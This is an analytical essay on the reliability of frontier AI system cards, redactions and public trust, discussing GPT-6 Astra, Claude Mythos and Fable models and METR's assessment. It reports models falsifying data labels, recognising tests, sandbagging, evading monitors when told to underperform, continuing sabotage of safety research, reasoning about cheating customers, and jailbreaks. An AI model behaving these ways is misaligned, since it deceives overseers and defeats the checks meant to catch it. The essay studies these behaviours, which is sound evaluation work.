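OpenAI treats the capability results in its GPT-6 Astra card as a lower bound, because a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompts, tools and time it had. It says changes such as better prompting, further training, longer runs and different software around the model could bring out more ability.

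Limits on time and computing power make the problem worse. In one of OpenAI's tests of AI research skill, the model gets a single graphics chip and five hours to improve a small language model, while the full version of the test allows ten hours. A failure after five hours is weak evidence about what the model could do in ten. Outside testers may also have little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra, and could run tests in bulk with the model's reasoning visible on only two of those days.

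OpenAI responds that it tries several ways of bringing out a model's ability and uses a helpful-only version for the most sensitive biology tests. These efforts are most convincing when the result is far below the threshold. Astra scored 0.45 on one biology test with a threshold of 0.75, and a better method probably wouldn't close that gap. A better method might close the smaller gap on another test, where Astra scored 0.528 and the threshold was 0.600.

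### When the test itself is faulty

One of the biology tests that OpenAI retired with the Astra card gave the model five protein designs that a standard prediction tool had rated as promising, and asked which of them actually bind to a target. Exactly one was correct every time, but OpenAI did not tell the model that. When staff read the transcripts, they found that some versions of the model saved during training had worked out that only one design was correct, because a variable name in the test environment included "single_true".

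With that hint, a model could score 20% by guessing the one right answer among five, which is two-thirds of OpenAI's 30% threshold for concern. The leak did not inflate Astra's published result, since both the ordinary and the helpful-only versions scored 0.0%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, had scored 7.6%, and it would be odd if Astra were worse at protein biology. Its zero may be due more to how it handled the unstated number of correct answers than to a lack of biological knowledge.

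OpenAI was already working on replacement tests before it began testing Astra, and it published results from the old ones one last time to share what it had learned. It also dropped a set of research questions from its tests of AI self-improvement after finding that some could not be answered under the test conditions. This kind of fault is easy to miss in a safety test because it lowers scores, and low scores are what people hope to see.

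### When every model passes

Safety tests become saturated just as tests of dangerous abilities do, but a top score on a safety test looks like good news. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override a developer's standing instructions. OpenAI calls that test saturated, and it has dropped two older prompt injection tests because they were saturated too.

A score like that shows the model resists the attacks in the test. Developers write those attacks in advance and train their models against similar ones, so scores will tend to rise over time whether or not the models can resist new attacks. Some attacks that Gray Swan collected from public competitions still succeeded against Astra, as described earlier.

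The usual remedy is a harder test, but building one from requests that earlier models handled badly, as OpenAI did, can exaggerate a new model's improvement. Suppose an old model and a new one each mishandle a random 5% of requests. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would score about 0% and the new one about 95%, although neither is safer. Real failures overlap much more, so the effect is smaller. OpenAI acknowledges the effect for its fixed jailbreak test, saying it expected older models to do worse because the prompts were designed to beat them.

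### Why scores from different cards rarely match up

A single scoring choice can also decide which model looks better. For example, on HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, longer answers have more chances to include the points that graders look for, so OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers.

| HealthBench | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
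|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in characters | 2,313 | 1,760 |
| Score before adjustment | 58.4 | 56.9 |
| Score after adjustment | 56.5 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.5 leads by 1.5 points before the adjustment, and Astra leads by 1.8 points after it. Both methods are defensible, but comparing one model's raw score from one source with the other's adjusted score from another would not be meaningful.

Older models' scores can also change from card to card, because OpenAI sometimes tests later versions than the ones it launched. This adds to the problem of outside testers seeing a different version from the one on sale. The safest comparisons are between models in the same table, but even those depend on the developer having tested each model fairly.

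### Corrections after release

Developers also make ordinary mistakes. Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Mythos Preview the day after publishing it, and both its June card and OpenAI's Astra card have changed several times.

| Card | Days after publication | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1 | Removed a quotation that came from a different model |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2 | Corrected the model's name on several charts |
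| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 16 | Changed the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | Added limits on what the alignment tests show, and removed a confusing chart |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19 | Revised health scores from a wrongly configured test |

The June summary overstated the risk, as the rating was already "very low" in the detailed section. This looks like carelessness rather than spin, but for more than two weeks anyone who read only the summary got the wrong rating for one of the most important judgements in the card.

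OpenAI's correction to the health scores is harder to assess because neither the change log nor the note above the table gives the old figures. Readers can't tell how large the error was unless they kept a copy of the earlier version. The additions on alignment matter more for the safety argument, and people who read the card at launch did not have them.

A change log is still much better than silent editing, and a card may have no corrections only because nobody has checked it. The logs would be more useful if developers listed the old value beside the new one.

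### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model might behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. Testers look for it in the model's written reasoning or in its internal activity.

Apollo's tests of Astra show that a low rate of misbehaviour is hard to interpret when the model may know it is being tested. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, a rate roughly 200 times lower. But across all the tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

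OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both Astra and Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a drop of 53%. Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Awareness that the models put into words therefore does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still could.

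Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5's good behaviour depends on recognising tests by weakening three patterns of internal activity linked to that recognition. It used 200 scenarios, chosen partly because the model often said it was being tested in them. Weakening one pattern made the model mention testing less and misbehave somewhat more, especially by accepting claims of authority it could not verify and by skipping approval steps. The model often noted the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Weakening the other two patterns had smaller and less consistent effects, and some meaningless patterns used as a control had effects of similar size, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much good behaviour depends on awareness of being tested.

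Models' awareness of being tested seems to be a growing problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that, by Anthropic's own scoring, this awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the November card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers can't correct the results without knowing the direction and size of the effect.

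Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. The testing company Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending business, and the model reasoned that it could skip paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". The UK's AI Security Institute is unsure how far similar reasoning explains Astra's simulated attacks on open-source projects. Evaluation awareness therefore makes both reassuring and alarming scores less informative, but it doesn't show that models are more dangerous than their scores suggest.

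More realistic tests help, up to a point. The institute used new methods to make its scenarios realistic, and Mythos 5 never mentioned being tested in those where it acted unprompted. But when the testers asked it to pick out the real record from a pair, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic adds that some scenarios have to look suspicious, because a test of whether a model will help buy nuclear material cannot resemble ordinary work.

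### Failing on purpose

A model that recognises a test of dangerous ability could also deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer might then release the model with too few safeguards.

Anthropic checked 2,440 transcripts of Mythos 5's tests in biology, hacking and AI research. An older model, Mythos Preview, graded them for signs of refusal or deliberate failure, and a researcher read the nine it scored as most suspicious. In six of them, the helpful-only version considered refusing but then did the task. In two, it wrote that it would not try its hardest on a hazardous part of a biology task. In the ninth, the model only declined to game a benchmark, which was harmless. Anthropic saw nothing concerning in the final version. It accepted that the helpful-only version's hesitation made the biology results somewhat less certain, but thought it unlikely to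 have affected them significantly.

This check works for a model that writes down its intentions. OpenAI found that Astra could often escape monitoring when told to underperform covertly, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. Nobody has reported Astra doing this without being told to. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol in its alignment tests, but evaluation awareness weakens those tests too, so they can't fully settle the doubt.

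### An outside reading of one card

In the summer of 2026, a centre at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined how well Anthropic's June card supported its claims. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a team led by Michael Riegler, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The team studied only the documents and did not test the models.

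They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some of these depended on Anthropic's internal software or private grading methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. Simula found similar practices across the industry. It rated Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and Google for its comparisons with competitors' models and its disclosure of contamination, but said Anthropic had stopped giving some details about contamination.

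The most serious charge is that Anthropic reported declines in safety quietly, under a reassuring headline. Simula gives three examples: the model had become about seven times more likely to compromise safety research, and it had become worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling the risk of self-harm.

The "seven times" figure comes from the AI Security Institute's tests, which Anthropic quotes in the card. In one test, the institute gave each model a record in which the model appeared to have already begun sabotaging a safety project. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for two Opus models. In tests where the sabotage had not already begun, Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research. Simula's summary doesn't mention that the 14% applies only to sabotage already under way, which makes the finding sound much worse than it was. The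 institute still called the increase noteworthy, partly because a deployed model might drift into bad behaviour and then persist in it.

Anthropic's executive summary omits the 14% and describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, so Simula's criticism is fair here. The criticism is less fair on self-harm, because the summary says that the model's responses had got worse in some ways and that new instructions in the consumer app had largely fixed the problem. The prompt injection results were mixed, with Anthropic reporting its best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark but Mythos 5 scoring between its two predecessors on other tests of agents.

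Simula also objected to a hidden safeguard. In the first version of the card, Anthropic said it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, to avoid speeding up competitors who might lack adequate safeguards. It said these limits would "not be visible to the user", so outsiders testing Fable 5 on this kind of work could have mistaken the safeguard for a lack of ability.

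Anthropic changed the safeguard on June 11, two days after the launch. Requests that trigger it now go to an Opus model, and users of Anthropic's own apps see a notice. Simula's summary does not mention the change. Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered Simula publicly, but the change addressed the part of the criticism that most directly affected outside testing.

### Numbers or judgement?

Critics say nobody can predict what a developer will decide from its test results, even when the results are accurate. Mowshowitz, who wanted Anthropic to name a cut-off in biology, calls the company's borderline decisions in general "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them are good.

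Anthropic has a reasonable case for defining its thresholds in words. Its upper biology threshold depends on whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist, and no benchmark measures that directly. Anthropic also argues in its card for Claude Opus 5 that determining exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less once the safeguards for that threshold are in place, as they are for its lower biology threshold.

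That argument is sound for a threshold whose safeguards already exist, but not for the next one up, where finding that the model has crossed it would mean delay or new restrictions. Without a cut-off, the company decides whether the model has crossed that threshold after seeing the scores and knowing the consequences of each answer.

OpenAI publishes numerical thresholds for its biology tests, but these have their own difficulties. It set the 30% threshold for the protein test using a survey of 20 experts and the judgement of its own specialists, and that threshold would have been no use for judging a model that had read the variable name. On another test, Astra falls above or below the threshold depending on how OpenAI counts refusals. OpenAI calls its thresholds "indicative" and still uses judgement to combine them.

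People can also disagree about whether a numerical threshold has been met when they measure it differently. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the company's pace of progress, as described earlier. Days before the Mythos 5.2 card came out in November, METR estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided in the card that the model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed. The next day, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

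Companies can rewrite either kind of threshold, as Anthropic did with its upper biology threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an update to its threshold for automated AI research. As a workable compromise, a company could name, before testing, the results that would normally change its decision, and explain publicly if it then decided otherwise. This would leave room for judgement when a test turns out to be broken, and make it easier to notice a company that repeatedly explained away high scores.

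### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM, a 2025 standard, covers how developers report tests of dangerous abilities, starting with chemical and biological ones. Under it, developers should explain what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. The model reports from spring 2025, described earlier, gave far less detail than this.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) cover AI tests of every kind. They reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 12 people (10, according to their abstract) to work out what information should accompany a published score, from the purpose of the test to whether anyone still maintains it. Since few people fill in new forms, they built software that gathers what is already public and marks what is missing. It also shows who reported each score and whether scores from different sources match.

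They applied it to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt. Where developers and outsiders had both reported the same result, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% margin in 51.9% of cases. This is a good reason not to put much weight on a small lead in a developer's own table.

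These figures describe AI testing in general, because the collection includes thousands of non-frontier models. A setting that is missing from the collection may appear in a document the software did not read. Riegler, who led the Simula analysis, is also one of the many co-authors, so the two criticisms are not entirely independent.

Better reporting would fix many of the problems with comparing scores, because readers who knew about an adjustment for length or a five-hour limit could allow for it. It would help less with faulty tests. By reading the transcripts, OpenAI's staff found that the name of a variable in its protein test revealed part of the answer. OpenAI could have filled in every field for that test, including the number of questions, the expert survey and the final score, without giving readers any hint of the flaw.

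## What is withheld, and can publication do harm?

Better reporting standards would fix omissions caused by haste or habit, but developers also withhold some information deliberately. They usually say that a flaw is still unpatched, that the details would help attackers or rival developers, or that the material is a trade secret.

### Reasons for leaving something out

The case for secrecy is strongest when a test has found a flaw in software that people are using. That is why OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and the operating system in GPT-6 Astra's long trials. Even a product's name would help an attacker, who would learn that searching that product for a day or two with a similar model would probably turn up a flaw. OpenAI revealed more about the two zero-days from its newer ExploitBench set. It disclosed that the set consisted of 20 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, so readers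 could guess roughly where the zero-days were while the company was still reporting them to the maintainers. This reason for secrecy no longer applies once users have installed the patch.

Anthropic says in its risk reports that it redacts text if publishing it would make misuse more likely, or if the public would gain too little to justify giving away business secrets. It has relied on these two grounds since its pilot report of October 2025. On the commercial ground, Anthropic itself weighs the public's interest against its own.

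Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force when the August 2026 risk report came out, has separate sections on redactions and outside review. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company must now disclose its redactions. Such disclosures can still tell readers very little. Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with "Appendix redacted" in the contents list of its February report. The entries on either side cover protection levels and the security of the model's weights, so the appendix probably concerns security too.

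Anthropic withheld details that might help competitors when it explained why Claude Mythos Preview had improved so much faster than earlier models. In a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it credited human researchers rather than AI assistance. It called its interviews with those researchers its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were "research-sensitive".

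A research method that would speed up a rival is also a trade secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a company is hiding it for safety or for profit. Anthropic would have a commercial reason to keep such methods secret even if it thought faster competitors were harmless.

Even redacted reports have included embarrassing facts. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on 133 million contractor chats over about eleven months, as The Next Web reported. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports, since Anthropic was volunteering alarming information. His praise depended on the company not silently omitting the worst of it.

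Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but not where something has been left out. Anthropic had no specific redactions in the February report on which it wanted METR's opinion, but the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including an internal staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the argument but not whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Some gaps become visible only when somebody asks about them. In his follow-up letter about Anthropic's hacking incidents, Congressman Casar listed questions the company had not fully answered, including how one of its models had tried to obtain funds and how close it came to succeeding.

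### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR got much more access to Anthropic than most outside testers get to a developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team with the working hours of two or three full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company, ending in late October. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup came from AI doing the research.

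Most of the numbers come from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Each estimate compares recent progress with an earlier period. For the overall judgement, that period is March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
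| The same, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. At that share, a total of 1.9 would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times. A total of 1.3 would give about 1.2, and a total of 3 would give 2.6. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling that the company can attribute to AI, so METR's public figures are compatible with Anthropic being well below it or well above it. Better evidence might narrow the range, but most of it isn't public.

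METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers whether those conclusions depended on the missing material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

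Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. The public can therefore read METR's conclusion that it saw no such bottleneck, but not the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them.

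Readers can still recalculate the trend for models that anyone can use. Mowshowitz acknowledges that a sceptic looking only at those models could argue that the Mythos models were a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The scores of unreleased models make that much harder to argue, and adding recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Readers can see these scores on a chart but can't run the models to check them.

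METR also compared the public and private versions of the August risk report. Anthropic had told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

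The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is below 2, but it hid how close the company was to its threshold. Neither of Anthropic's grounds for redaction explains this well, because admitting that the true figure might exceed two would not have revealed research methods to a rival or helped an attacker. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

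Anthropic defended the redactions in a December 4 letter to a British parliamentary committee. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but had removed information that was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

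The concern about other developers is reasonable if AI is advancing too fast, as Anthropic believes, because a published shortcut would speed up every company that adopted it. But the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

### Claude Mythos Preview: warning or advertisement?

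On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published a long system card for it, but most readers of the card could not use the model. Anthropic gave access only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. These organisations could use the model to find and repair flaws before its abilities became widely available. Anthropic said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards, and it did so nine weeks later with Fable 5.

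Everyone else could learn from the card what kind of attack to prepare for. Mowshowitz thinks people should take such warnings more seriously. He argues that AI companies had publicly said for some time that their private information was alarming, so nobody should have been surprised when METR looked at it and was alarmed too.

Sceptics argue that claims of danger also advertise the product. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, thought the Mythos announcement was probably somewhere between the greatest marketing hype ever and an appropriate level of caution. People in the industry told him the model was good and useful but "not magical".

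Security teams want the same hacking skills that make a model dangerous. In the announcement launching Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic warned that such skills could cause serious damage if misused and also said the model had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world".

Outside tests are the best way to check whether such a claim is only advertising, and Mythos Preview did well in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, as described earlier. The warning was also timely, since GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with the same kind of ability, arrived less than five months later.

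Anthropic's decision to limit access is weaker evidence of its sincerity. Turning customers away normally costs money, but the company may not have had enough computing power to serve many more. In June it rationed Fable 5 on subscription plans because it could not predict whether it would have the capacity to meet demand. Mythos Preview was restricted as a precaution, but it was also an expensive product that cost more than twice as much as its successor.

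The timing of the warning is also in dispute. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to publish a discussion of the added risk when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. gentic.news argues that the discussion came late because outsiders had access weeks before April 7. Anthropic could answer that sharing a model with selected partners is not public deployment, but that reading would let a company give a dangerous model to hundreds of organisations before it had to publish anything.

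### The June suspension

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, was an export control, a type of rule that governments more often use for weapons and advanced chips. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for all customers but left its other models running. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

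The government cited national security, and its letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed the cause was a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which the company said other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence.

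Anthropic argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Here the government was the one withholding evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether Anthropic had played down the danger or officials had exaggerated it.

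Others doubted that security was the real motive. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026) blamed President Trump's six-year-old grudge, drawing on what White House officials had told Axios. This opinion writer's interpretation is contested.

The restrictions ended in two stages. On June 26, the Commerce Department sent a letter allowing Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but the letter did not mention the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two models no longer needed an export licence (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier described earlier. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic said that government researchers had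 tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, the original order is harder to justify.

Anthropic's statement gives no sign that the test results in its system card prompted the order, but the episode could still discourage openness. Three days earlier, Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that the UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. A company that expects officials to suspend a model over a much narrower weakness than that has a reason to leave such findings out. The government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

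### Alternatives to full publication

Alternatively, a developer can let an outsider read the text it redacted and report on it. For its October 2025 pilot, Anthropic showed everything it had removed to METR and to an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. Readers still could not see the text, but they did not have to rely only on Anthropic's word.

METR now includes a standard statement about redactions in its reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions except where noted. METR's November statement about Anthropic was far less reassuring. Because METR has published both kinds of statement, readers have some reason to believe the reassuring ones. But METR needs the companies' permission to do this work. Anthropic's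 Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can demand an outside review without waiting for management to offer one, but The Next Web reported in August that it had not done so.

Some withheld information becomes less sensitive over time, so developers could publish it later. OpenAI could name the browser and the operating system once their users have had time to update, and readers could then check its claims with the makers. Research methods also become less sensitive as rivals catch up, though nobody can predict when that will happen. California already requires large developers to keep unredacted copies for five years, which would make later publication practical. White's letter gave no date for releasing any of the METR material. A developer could at least say that it would reconsider after a particular event, such as a competitor publishing the same method.

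Confidential reports to public bodies are faster and can include details that would never be safe to publish, such as an unpatched flaw. The EU's code relies mainly on confidential reporting. But the public then has to trust officials to understand the material and act on it, and every additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

Legislators and regulators can also demand evidence. On October 26, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives in a widening investigation, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full METR report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

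In his December 4 reply for the British committee, Byrne accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still share it in confidence with a parliamentary committee. He asked for the unredacted report by December 11. The committee does not build AI models, so if Anthropic refuses again, it will need a better reason than the risk of helping competitors. It could cite the danger of a leak, for example.

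## Does disclosure build public trust?

Anthropic's exchange with the British committee is about how much a company has to show before people are right to believe it. People may trust a developer that doesn't deserve it, so safety reports are most useful if they help people tell which developers do.

Suppose there are ten developers, five careful and five careless, and the public trusts all ten. After reading the reports, people trust four of the careful developers and one of the careless ones. Total trust has halved, but people are now right about eight developers instead of five. If the public had instead started out trusting none of the developers and the reports persuaded it to trust all ten, trust would have risen, but people would still be right about only five.

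### O'Neill's argument

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, argued that people should aim to place trust well, not just place more of it. She was writing about hospitals, schools, universities and the police. Governments had spent two decades adding targets, audits and published league tables to these services, while people reported more mistrust.

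O'Neill argues that people cannot avoid trust altogether, because no guarantee is complete. Auditors check accounts, for example, but somebody has to trust the auditors. To place trust well, people need information and a way to judge it, and publication often provides only the information. Publication also may not make people more honest, because those who know their words will become public may write blandly or distort the truth. She thinks deception damages trust much more than secrecy does, and points out that patients have long trusted doctors who keep their records confidential. It helps if people can trace a particular claim to its source and run some checks on it.

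She also thought that published indicators distort the work they measure. A school has a reason to choose an easier exam, and a hospital can shorten its waiting list by favouring quick procedures over urgent ones. AI developers face similar pressure to train a model against the kinds of attack that appear in their published tests.

O'Neill wanted professionals to account for their work to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence. She doubted that reports improve by becoming "wholly standardised or relentlessly detailed". The reporting standards for AI tests do ask developers for more detail in a more uniform format, but that detail is for experts, who need the wording of the prompt and the time limit to repeat a test. Most other people need a judgement from somebody who has looked at those details.

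O'Neill's tolerance of secrecy is harder to apply to frontier AI. A patient can question the doctor and see whether the treatment works, but waiting for an attack is an unacceptable way to learn whether a developer's biology safeguards were adequate. Secrecy can also help a company mislead people without saying anything false, as when Anthropic's public wording hid how close its research speed-up was to a factor of two. O'Neill accepts that some kinds of secrecy support deception, so her argument doesn't excuse this kind.

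### How disclosure could earn trust

Other people can test a claim once it is published. They can test Anthropic's statement about critical-severity jailbreaks, for example, and METR could criticise the company's wording on its research speed-up only because it could compare a public statement with the private estimate.

False claims can also lead to fines and lawsuits, which gives cautious companies a reason to publish nothing. Penalties for dishonesty therefore work best alongside a duty to publish, as in California.

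Members of the public also don't have to read the reports themselves. The Future of Life Institute gives seven reviewers evidence that includes model cards, and they write justifications for their grades and recommend improvements. Someone who never opens a system card can look at the grades in a minute. The institute also had to send companies a questionnaire to fill gaps in what they had published, so even a careful reader of the cards would have missed some of the evidence.

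Readers who rely on reviewers still have to decide whether to trust them, as O'Neill would expect. But comparing a few reviewers, who can criticise one another in public, is easier than judging hundreds of pages on biology and hacking. Reviewers also make mistakes, as Simula did with the sabotage figure, but anyone can find these mistakes by checking the public card.

Disclosing bad news can raise trust among expert readers, as it did when Mowshowitz read Anthropic's August risk report. The report mentioned unfiltered contractor chats, which a developer that only wanted to look safe would have had little reason to disclose.

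### Why the reports may fail most readers

At three minutes a page, Anthropic's 212-page September card takes more than ten hours to read, and the company published another card three weeks later. Participants interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) had doubts about even much shorter cards. One wondered how many people would read all the information in a standard model card in advance when they were busy at work. Another thought the format was fantastic for an engineer building a model but was unsure what that engineer's client would need.

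Shorter reports can leave out detail that some readers want. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes a study of brief cards on the risks and benefits of particular uses of AI, such as licence plate detectors. Some participants found the cards too simple, including two compliance experts, whose work depends on documents like these. One wanted a full explanation of the material, and the other wanted guidance on the complex parts of the system.

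A developer can publish a short version and a long one, as OpenAI does with its safety overview and system card. This is probably the best arrangement, but most people will see only the short version, so an error in a summary, like the wrong risk rating in Anthropic's June card, may do more damage than one deep in the full document.

Careful readers also can't correct for tests that the company chose and graded itself. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce "well-calibrated trust", meaning as much trust as a company deserves. Many of the relevant details are confidential for good reasons, and experts have to interpret the rest.

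Disclosure can also make a company look worse than a competitor that never checked. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its old test records. If another developer had the same problem but never searched, it would report no incidents, and anyone who only counts reported incidents would prefer it to Anthropic. If customers and journalists reason this way, developers have an incentive to search less thoroughly.

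### What people tell pollsters

Surveys generally find more distrust than trust in the companies behind AI, but they ask about different things. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked about American companies that develop and use AI, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asked about businesses in general. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked about AI companies. The largest survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), asked mainly about AI systems.

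| Survey | Dates and sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026, 5,119 US adults | US companies developing and using AI responsibly | 33% have at least some confidence, 59% little or none |
| Gallup | 2026, US adults | Businesses using AI responsibly | 27% trust them "a lot" or "some" |
| Morning Consult | May 2026, 1,048 Americans | AI companies using AI responsibly | Distrust exceeds trust by 14 points |
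| University of Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024 to January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries | Willingness to trust AI systems | 46% are willing |

Pew Research Center had asked the same question in August 2024, and 59% had little or no confidence then too. Developers published many safety reports over those 18 months, but the polls don't isolate the reports' effect on confidence. The reports may have raised confidence while other news lowered it, or most respondents may never have heard of a system card.

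Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. It fell to 27% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026. The later fall makes it hard to credit disclosure for the earlier rise. The question also covers businesses such as banks and shops that use AI, and people may have had those in mind instead of the companies that build frontier models.

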